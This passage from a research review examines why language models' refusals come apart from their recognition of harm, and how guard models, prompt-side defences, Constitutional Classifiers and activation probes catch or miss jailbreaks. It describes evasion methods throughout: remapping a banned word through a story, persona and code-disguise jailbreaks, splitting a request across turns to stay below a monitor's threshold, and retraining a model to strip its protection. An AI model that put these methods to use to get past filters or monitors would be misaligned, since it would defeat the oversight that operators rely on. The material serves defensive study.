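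Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the end of the request and at the end of the whole prompt. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered had hidden states close to those of harmful requests it refused. By the end of the prompt, they were closer to harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were close to other harmless requests at the first position and to refused harmful requests at the second. The hidden state therefore reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and the coming decision at the end of the prompt. To get a harmfulness direction, Zhao and colleagues took the average hidden state for harmful requests at the end of the request and subtracted the average for harmless ones. Their slides give a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction in Llama 2.

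Adding the harmfulness direction also made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. The researchers therefore described a user's request, such as making a cake, and asked the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model normally answers "No" for the cake. It tended to switch to "Certainly" when the harmfulness direction was added, but generally still answered "No" when the refusal direction was added.

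In the discussion below *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' blog summary, a reader objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words of refusal. This weakens half of the test, because if the direction pushes the model to write "No" whatever the question, "No" is poor evidence that its judgement of the cake is unchanged. In the slides, adding the refusal direction also changed the answer for a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, this would mean that pushing the model towards refusal made a harmful request seem harmless. The other half of the test holds up better, because a direction that merely elicited words of refusal would not produce "Certainly".

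The finding has only partly replicated. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reported that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the harmfulness direction reversed no answers in a stricter run on Llama that matched the size of the push and compared it with random directions.

Zhao and colleagues also examined jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The refusal signal was low across their jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some. In those cases the model appears to have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The harmfulness direction also varied more between types of harm than the refusal direction did, so a harmfulness direction computed from one type of harm may miss another.

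One possible reason for the split is that the two signals come from different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content had nearly reached its final pretraining form well before safety training began. Safety training then rotated it by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. An exploratory post, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the finished model, while those from any later stage had a much larger one. Safety training thus seems to build refusal mostly from scratch, on top of a partly formed representation of harm. OLMo is a weak test of this, though, since it refused only about 17% of the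 most severe requests in one of Reblitz-Richardson's test sets.

### How the link changes from layer to layer

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, the connection between them may be stronger at some layers than at others. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed a direction for each signal at every layer from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar between layers 20 and 28. Qwen-2.5-7B had no such peak in its middle layers, and the similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, so the layer-12 peak does not generalise to all language models.

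In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the same relation differently, by comparing the models' hidden states with and without the attention heads most involved in refusal. This let them estimate a recognition direction while refusal was largely switched off. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the recognition and refusal directions were almost opposite in the early layers, with a similarity near −0.9. In deep layers, their similarity came close to that of random pairs, which are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions. The two studies' results differ for the early layers even in the same Llama model, probably because the studies define the directions differently, but both show a separation in its late layers.

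Low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions means that one signal could change without the other, but doesn't show that this happens. In Llama 2 the similarity was about 0.1, yet adding the harmfulness direction still produced refusals. A later layer can detect a signal along one direction and write its response along another, even a perpendicular one, so similarity measurements have to be checked against the model's behaviour.

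Wu and colleagues made such a check with 100 prompts that could be read innocently or harmfully, which is about as close as this work comes to remapped words. They added the recognition direction and counted how often the model took the harmful reading. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Prompts read as harmful | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% |
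| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% |

Llama mostly answered in the harmful sense and added a warning. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognition does not by itself trigger refusal, but their results support this only for Llama. Mistral and Qwen nearly always refused when pushed towards the harmful reading, even though the two directions were almost perpendicular in late layers.

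Two further experiments help show how late the outcome can still change. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied a system that varies how much processing each token gets. A probe at layer 16 scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one in about 95% of random pairs. In two examples where the probe clearly flagged the request, changing a single later processing decision reversed whether the final answer was safe. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the hidden states between matched requests in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing harmful content reduced the refusal signal when the swap came before layer 15, but had no clear effect at layer 16. Adding harmful content at layer 16 still raised the signal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal is settled early in Llama. The layer-16 results also mean that, if refusal is not yet settled, the model can still be moved towards it halfway through its layers.

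In the same experiments, a single harm direction reproduced only 59% of the full swap's effect on Llama's refusal signal at layer 12, compared with 85% for a broader set of moral directions. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on more than one signal of harm, so other signals could still support a refusal when the reading on the harmfulness direction is weak.

Models that reason before replying may commit to refusing or answering even later. When Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an analysis that pointed to harm, the model refused all seven harmless requests. When the analysis instead excused the request, the model answered six of ten requests that it normally refused. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that a reasoning model can revise its first assessment in either direction.

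### How jailbreaks separate the two signals

Chua and colleagues then measured both signals in prompts that had jailbroken Llama-3.1-8B. These jailbreaks worked by giving the model a persona, automatically rewriting the request, or disguising it as computer code. At layer 27, where the directions are far apart, the signals differed among the three kinds of jailbreak.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harmfulness signal in the reply |
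|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting | Below that of harmless prompts | Present | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Only the persona prompts fit the idea that a model recognises harm and still fails to refuse. With rewritten requests, the model seems to miss the harm at first, and with code it misses nearly everything. The rewritten requests also fit poorly with the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. The model complied with them even though the refusal signal was present at layer 27, so that signal is evidently not enough to produce a refusal. The groups were less distinct in Qwen, where persona prompts and rewritten requests both gave moderate to high readings on both signals.

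To track the signals in the reply, Chua and colleagues averaged hidden states over its first 32 tokens and computed two new directions. The new harmfulness direction is the average for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones. The new refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies. The model would not normally write harmful replies to plain requests, so they obtained some by removing the original refusal direction.

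Replies to persona prompts and rewritten requests gave strong harmfulness readings, even where the request itself had not, so the model did recognise harm as it wrote. The refusal signal also rose, but the model kept answering. Chua and colleagues think the signal rose too late to change a reply the model had already begun. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

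The strength of the recovery is a little uncertain, because the researchers plotted each kind of jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked. The recovery may also simply reflect the wording of the reply. A harmful reply usually contains openly harmful words, which the model will register whatever the request looked like. Code replies, which keep part of their disguise, gave a weaker reading.

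### Training that ties recognition to refusal

If jailbreaks succeed by separating the two signals, training might help by making them appear together. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, starts from two cosine similarities. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the similarity between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the end of the request, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the formatting token after it. For a harmful request, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

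$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with a target $m$ of 0.5. Each term is zero once its signal reaches the target. A request with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For a harmless request, any positive signal counts as a loss:

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

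The researchers apply the same formulas to the reply, using its own two directions and the average over its first 32 tokens. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{reply}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + 10\,L_{\text{keep}}.$$

$L_{\text{refuse}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests, as ordinary fine-tuning does. $L_{\text{keep}}$ penalises any change in the model's predictions on harmless conversations, and its large coefficient protects the model's general ability. Training adjusts only added weights, which amount to about 1% of the model's size. It targets up to four layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are far apart but each still matches its counterpart in the reply (layers 25 to 28 in Llama). The researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps because training gradually shifts them.

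No term in this loss makes one signal depend on the other, so training could reduce the loss by raising each signal separately. However, the two directions became much more similar in the trained layers and stayed so in the layers above.

HARC reduced average attack success by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, across four attacks with 100 harmful requests each. To measure attack success, the researchers had GPT-4o grade each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), then converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1, so the result is not a percentage of requests.

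| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of four attacks | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
| Attack success, disguise as code only | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Refusals on a second harmless set | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Average score on five ability tests | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

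Other methods sometimes stopped more attacks than HARC but did worse on other measures. Direct preference optimisation reduced attack success on Llama to 0.067, but the model then refused 48.8% of the alarming but harmless requests. HARC cut attack success from 0.618 to 0.064 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and from 0.523 to 0.148 on the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Wrong refusals increased more at that size, rising on the second harmless set from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen.

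Tying the signals together accounts for only part of the gain. In a comparison on three of the attacks, the researchers trained models with only $L_{\text{refuse}}$ and $L_{\text{keep}}$, leaving out both terms that act on the directions. This fairly ordinary refusal training cut attack success on Llama from 0.492 to 0.233, about 70% of the improvement from the full method, which reached 0.120. On Qwen it cut attack success from 0.631 to 0.400, about half of the improvement from the full method, which reached 0.173. Applying the two direction terms to the prompt alone or the reply alone worked about as well against attacks on Llama as applying them to both, and the prompt alone did slightly better on Qwen. Using both mainly reduced wrong refusals.

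The code disguise remained the hardest case. Chua and colleagues argue that training can only amplify an existing signal, and that a hidden state almost perpendicular to both directions provides none for the loss to use. This does not follow from their formula. If $\theta$ is the angle between a hidden state $h$ and a direction, the slope of the cosine is $\sin\theta / \lVert h \rVert$, which is largest at a right angle. A simpler explanation is that the training set contained none of the code prompts. What the model learned from other harmful requests would then have carried over to jailbreaks with similar hidden states, but not to the code prompts, whose hidden states resembled those of harmless requests. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation.

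HARC should help most against persona prompts, the only kind of attack in which Llama represented the harm without a refusal signal, but the four test attacks did not include them. Chua and colleagues also did not test optimised strings like the one Arditi and colleagues studied, or adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of HARC. When they tested an attacker who could retrain the model, about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo the protection.

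### Where remapped words might fit

None of these experiments used remapped words, so applying their results to remapped words means inferring across different studies and models. The redefined words in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* took on their new meaning only after layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal most alike at about that layer and furthest apart in late layers. A meaning that forms late would therefore arrive where harm and refusal are least connected. This refines the early-check explanation, which would require only that recognition of harm becomes less able to trigger refusal as processing goes on, not that refusal depends on a single early check.

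The evidence for that last step is mixed. Llama seldom refused when Wu and colleagues pushed it towards harmful readings, which is consistent with that step. But Mistral and Qwen did refuse after the same kind of push, and harmful content inserted at layer 16 still raised Llama's refusal signal. The two measurements also concern different tokens. The late meaning appears at the remapped word, whereas Chua and colleagues took their directions from the end of the request and the formatting after it.

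A more direct test would measure the harmfulness and refusal signals in remapped requests and compare them with those in the other jailbreaks. If the harmfulness signal is present at the end of the request but the refusal signal is missing, remapped requests resemble persona prompts, and strengthening the link between the two signals could help. If both signals are missing, remapped requests resemble requests disguised as code, for which HARC did little.

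The model may have less chance to recognise the harm while writing its reply than it does with other jailbreaks. If it keeps writing "letter" for "mouse", the openly harmful words that could restore recognition never appear. The surrounding description might still restore it, as it did to some extent for code, and the harm would be easier to recognise if the reply returned to ordinary wording.

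## Tests of filters that read text

Whether a text filter catches a remapped request depends on how much of the conversation it receives and how well it can interpret the words in that context.

### One remapping, four designs

Suppose a chatbot's operator forbids it to discuss mice. A user sends a short story in which a "letter" squeaks, steals cheese and hides from the cat. The story never uses the word "mouse". The user then asks in a second message, "What do letters eat in winter?" The chatbot replies, "Letters live on stored seeds and any crumbs they find." Four kinds of filter could check this conversation.

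| Filter | Text it judges | Evidence of mice in that text |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Every message, word by word | None, because "mouse" never appears |
| Classifier of a single message | The question alone | None, though the question is odd |
| Classifier of the whole prompt | The story and the question | The squeaking, the cheese and the cat |
| Classifier of the reply | The answer alone | The seeds and crumbs, which suggest a small animal |

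Even a carefully compiled word list cannot catch the remapped word. It would catch an explicit definition such as "letter means mouse", which contains the banned word "mouse", but the story conveys the new meaning through examples. Adding "letter" to the list would also block ordinary questions about posting letters.

A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, here allowed and forbidden. A classifier that reads only the latest message cannot take context into account, however well it is trained. If one user asks a question to get forbidden information and another asks exactly the same question after a story about enchanted letters that eat ink, the classifier has no basis for blocking one and allowing the other.

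A classifier that reads the whole prompt also receives the stories, which differ. If it is a language model, it can infer what "letter" means from the same context as the chatbot. Developers call such filters guard models. Llama Guard, for instance, is a family of Meta's Llama models fine-tuned to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

Whether a reply classifier catches an answer depends on how the chatbot phrases it. If the chatbot slips back into ordinary wording and writes "mice", even a word list would catch it. But the answer "Mostly seeds" could be about sparrows as easily as mice, so the classifier might miss it.

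### What limits a guard model

A guard model runs on every message, so operators have a reason to keep it small. *UniGuard* (2026) compares open guards with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chat models have. The smallest Gemma 3 models mostly missed the new meaning of a remapped word. If "letter" is remapped to mean "mouse", a small guard could likewise take the word literally while the larger model behind it uses the new meaning.

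For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers trained classifiers from five sizes of one model on the same data. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the larger classifiers caught more attacks. The larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Many guards also receive too little of the conversation. *SafeDream* (2026) ran five guard methods on each turn independently, so the story about the letter and the question about its diet would never reach a guard together. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes that harmful intent may emerge over several exchanges without being identifiable in any one of them, and cites evidence that guards remain vulnerable to such attacks even when they read whole sessions.

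Giving a guard more text can cause errors. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful requests. Each guard judged a request alone and then with five Wikipedia passages on related subjects. The passages were harmless and did not change the request, yet they reversed 10.9% of the verdicts on average. Of those reversals, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases. When the guards judged replies instead of requests, an average of 8.4% of verdicts were reversed.

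A single passage was enough to cause most of these reversals, and letting the gpt-oss models reason for longer helped only slightly. A guard that has to detect remapping needs the surrounding text, because the new meaning comes from there, so it has to use the story about the squeaking letter while disregarding the encyclopaedia article.

Even when a guard is given the right text, it may recognise only the kinds of wording it was trained on. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them newly written. The most accurate guard overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that some guards had been trained on the public prompts. However, many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or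 ordinary business, which may be harder to classify even for a guard trained on similar wording, so the drop may reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The drop varied widely between guards and was only 6.5 percentage points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

Two of the guards sometimes failed in a stranger way. Instead of labelling a harmful request, they answered it.

Guards that raise few false alarms may also miss most harmful requests. In Young's test, the three Llama Guard models allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. More recent tests on different sets of harmless prompts also found low false alarm rates, 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) and 1.83% for Llama Guard in *HE-Guardrail*.

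Developers already test filters on the reverse of remapping, which is a harmless prompt that contains harmful-looking words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), for example, checks for false alarms on such prompts. A test of remapping would use prompts in which harmless-looking words have a forbidden meaning, and harmless remappings for comparison.

### An audit of defences on the prompt side

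Guard models are one kind of defence that works on the prompt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) audited six other defences of this kind that people can add to a model running on their own computer. Most earlier tests of such defences used automated attacks, many of which append a machine-optimised string of near-gibberish to a request. This audit used fluent prompts, in which the harm lies in the meaning of the text. For each defence, Pratap and colleagues identified the assumption about attacks that it relies on and predicted, before looking at the results, how it would fail if that assumption were false.

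One audit tested six open-weight models, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, on 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts included role play, paraphrases and hypothetical scenarios. The audit produced 13,800 records, including runs of some defences at several settings. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each reply complied with the harmful request, and three people checked a subset of its verdicts.

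| Defence | What it does to the prompt | What it assumes about attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | Small edits break them | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what remains | The harmful part is an added ending | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps | Refilling removes the attack | 10.7% |
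| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites it in seven ways and takes a majority vote | Rewording breaks them | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | They look unnatural | 11.5% |

None of these five defences protected consistently, and the choice of model mattered far more. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which would fit with the harm being spread throughout the text.

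The perplexity filter's detector failed completely, with no detections in 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a reference model. For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\right).$$

If every token in a 20-token passage has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If one of those tokens is instead "letter" where "mouse" belongs, with a probability of only 1 in 2,000, the perplexity rises to about 25. About 90% of the machine-optimised strings the filter was designed to catch have a perplexity above 1,000. A threshold low enough to catch the remapped passage would also flag much ordinary writing.

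The sixth defence monitors a conversation. After each turn $i$, it estimates how much more probable the turn would be in a harmful conversation than in a harmless one, takes the logarithm $\ell_i$ of that ratio and updates a running total,

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i).$$

The filter raises an alarm when the total of the message scores $\ell_i$ reaches a threshold. This total is the same as the sum behind the Bayesian odds in the "letter" example, except that it cannot fall below zero. If an attacker divides a request into four innocent-looking messages, each $\ell_i$ is close to zero and the total stays small.

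Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 such conversations, and 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged only 306 of these, or 12.1%. It also flagged 523 of the 3,474 other conversations, a false-alarm rate of 15.1%. An earlier study of this kind of monitor had reported a 93% success rate, but Pratap and colleagues say the individual steps in that study's conversations were more suspicious.

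The audit of the monitor counts every conversation that did not end in a jailbreak as clean, which appears to include attacks that the model refused. Flagging a failed attack is not a false alarm in the usual sense, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary users might be different. A keyword search scored each turn in half of the conversations and a language model did so in the other half, but the audit reports only the combined result. The 12.1% therefore doesn't show how well a language model would score turns on its own, and Pratap and colleagues call separate results the most important follow-up for the monitor.

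They also conclude that defences can make models less safe. In their clearest case, 38 of 100 attacks on Phi-4 succeeded with SmoothLLM, compared with 24 without it. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison ($p \approx 0.03$), but the audit made 30 comparisons and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Results also varied for reasons unrelated to the defences. Gemma 4 refused every prompt when it had no defence, but 5% of attacks succeeded when the perplexity filter was in place. The filter can only block prompts, so it cannot have caused the increase.

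The audit is good evidence that defences against gibberish do not carry over to fluent text. It provides little evidence about guard models, which it used only to judge replies, and its prompts did not focus on remapped words. Rewriting might work better on prompts with remapped words than it did in the audit. If a model restated the question about letters in plain language, it might write "mouse", and a simple filter could then catch the word.

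### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in January 2025, was the first large test of trained classifiers on both a model's inputs and its outputs. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted subjects. One version forbade help with obtaining restricted chemicals but permitted explanations of school chemistry.

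A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote example requests and replies for every category. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Including the permitted categories improved detection by more than 40% with false alarms held to a fixed limit, presumably because the classifiers learned from them where the boundary between permitted and prohibited content lay.

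The input classifier reads the whole dialogue so far. The output classifier reads only the reply, updating its score with every new token and stopping the reply once the score passes a threshold. In a check of about 10,000 replies to attacks, 1.17% revealed harmful information before the cut-off.

Anthropic tested a prototype filter by inviting 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a success. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful participant matched that model's detail on six questions across all attempts.

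The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. It blocked 95% of automated attacks that its training had not included, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human participants attacked only the prototype, so their results and the 0.38-point increase apply to different systems.

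Some users also have questions wrongly blocked much more often than the average. The later version wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the smaller ones blocked some questions because they did not understand them.

Participants' two most successful methods were rewording questions in innocuous terms, which is related to remapping, and getting the model to give very long answers, which could score well without much useful content. The researchers argue that both methods exploited the grading more than the classifiers, because many high-scoring replies were less useful than an unprotected model's. That may be right, but they also concede that their grading had trouble separating general knowledge from practical help,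 so the test doesn't show how often innocuous wording obtained something dangerous.

### The case for text filters

A developer can change a text filter without retraining the model it protects. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported method, not possible variants of it. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

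Updates can also loosen a filter. When Fable 5 launched, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic later loosened the classifier by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retraining it.

Fable 5's classifiers also have a "safety margin", Anthropic's term for deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. The margin could help catch remapping when a request shows some signs of a second meaning but no clear evidence of one. But it would also block some harmless requests from people who use words oddly, such as poets and players of word games.

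Filters have not yet kept pace with the newest models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could catch up.

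Text filters are also easier to inspect than hidden states. A reviewer can read a filter's rules and the text it blocked, and can find the word at which the output classifier's score crossed the threshold. This doesn't fully explain the decision, because a guard model's internal calculations are as hard to interpret as any language model's. But a chemist who knows nothing about neural networks can still recognise a wrong decision and propose a better rule.

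The strongest argument for text filters is that they can check the reply. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways but usually wants usable information in the reply, and a filter can look for that information however the request was worded. On a sample of prompts from the human test, attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model about 14% of the time. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

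Output classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest this happened because an unfamiliar prompt can still produce a familiar kind of reply, and because some unfamiliar attacks impaired the model so much that its replies looked suspicious.

This argument is weaker when the reply keeps the substitute word. The user who decided that "letter" means mouse can translate the answer back, so the forbidden word never has to appear. An output classifier that has not seen the story must infer the subject from the rest of the reply. The first Constitutional Classifiers relied on the input classifier for this, with instructions to flag any attempt to teach the model a code, even a harmless one. That rule works better on an announced code than on a story that gradually changes what "letter" means. Applied literally, it would also block harmless uses, such as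 children inventing a secret language.

A reply that keeps the substitute word can still reveal its subject through other words. A useful answer about mice would mention nests, tails, litters and the traps that catch them, and few other subjects fit all of those. The more detail a reply gives, the easier its subject is to identify. To hide the other revealing words, the user would have to give each one a new meaning in the prompt, where a classifier that reads the whole prompt could detect the substitutions.

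This is a good reason to judge the prompt and the reply together. Anthropic has since replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains that Anthropic made the change because substitutions could make a reply look harmless when read alone. In the "letter" example, an exchange classifier would receive the story, the question and the answer. It would have all the text the chatbot had, so if it still missed the mouse, the cause would be its ability or its training.

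## Tests of monitors that read internal activity

A text filter has to work out for itself what "letter" means, but an activation monitor may not need to, because the protected model already does so. If the model has interpreted the letters in the story as mice, its hidden states should carry that meaning, and a small classifier might read it there with very little extra compute. Remapping aside, developers also want activation monitors because a model that solves problems without writing out its reasoning leaves less text for a filter to judge. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

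### From a probe to a safeguard

The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. For the hidden state $h_t$ of token $t$, the score is

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b,$$

where training on labelled conversations sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A score above zero means that the probe rates harm as more likely than not. To make a safeguard out of this, a developer has to choose which layers to read, how to combine the scores of many tokens and how high the combined score must be to trigger an alarm.

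Probe designs differ most in which layers they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Constitutional Classifiers++* joined the hidden states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list per token. This probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a stored collection when it used all layers, and more when it used fewer.

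The labels used to train the probe apply to whole conversations, not to individual tokens. Two conversations may open with the same story about enchanted letters, and only one may go on to a forbidden question. Ordinary training would push the story's scores towards the middle, between harmless and harmful, because the same words appear under both labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this by weighting each token's error by $e^{\bar s_t}$, where $\bar s_t$ is the average score over the latest 16 tokens. A token where that average is −3 then counts about 150 times less than one where it is 2. This lets the probe rate the story as harmless and raise its score only when the question arrives.

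A monitor's threshold determines how many ordinary users it will disturb. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set the threshold so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Many academic prototypes allow 5% false alarms. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a 5% rate produces about 50,000 false alarms, compared with about 1,000 at 0.1%. A detection rate measured at 5% is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor would perform in a real product.

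Probes add little computation because the protected model already produces the hidden states they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs fewer than 400,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. However, a probe works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on.

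### Long conversations and reworded requests

Suppose a probe gives every harmless token a score of −2 and every token of a 20-token harmful request a score of 4. In a conversation of 40 tokens, the average score is 1, and the monitor raises an alarm. In a conversation of 2,000 tokens with the same request, the average is −1.94, close to the −2 of a harmless conversation.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this, but a long text is more likely to contain a stray high score. A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the harmful request still scores 4, while a window with one harmless token scoring 8 and nine ordinary ones averages only −1. In live use, *Constitutional Classifiers++* keeps a running average, $m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This requires storing only one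 number and lets the system stop a reply partway through.

Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of this choice. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, on conversations that became malicious over several turns, and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Attacks missed over several turns | Rewritten attacks missed |
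|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe with learned token weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe trained with token weights, highest scores used in the test | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Probe with token weights, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

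Averaging over short windows largely solved the problem with long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but required 22 times the resources. The researchers selected the windowed probe for further work, though it still had difficulty detecting attacks over several turns. The only probe in the table that caught nearly all of these attacks also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security.

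The rewritten attacks are the most relevant to remapping because they hide the request in an innocently worded story, though they don't redefine any words. The language model that read the text missed half as many of these attacks as the selected probe did, which is evidence against a general advantage for hidden-state monitors on disguised requests. But when the researchers combined the scores from the same kind of probe differently, it missed only 23.0%, with a 1.9% false alarm rate on long prompts. The hidden states therefore held more evidence of harm than the selected probe used. On a set of publicly known jailbreaks, the selected probe did better, missing 2.4% while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%.

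Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked at least as well as using either alone. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and the cost was about a fiftieth as much. The study covers only prompts, so it does not show how well these probes would work on replies.

### What a probe could read from a remapped word

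A word list misses the question "What do letters eat in winter?" A probe trained on plain conversations about mice should respond to it if the hidden state of "letters" resembles the usual hidden state of "mice".

But a probe trained on plain wording might depend on the wording. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when the printed word is "mice" and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the meaning is mice. In plain text the two numbers always agree, so nothing in the training data indicates which of them matters, and training may divide the weight between them:

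$$s = 3 \times \text{word} + 3 \times \text{meaning} - 4.$$

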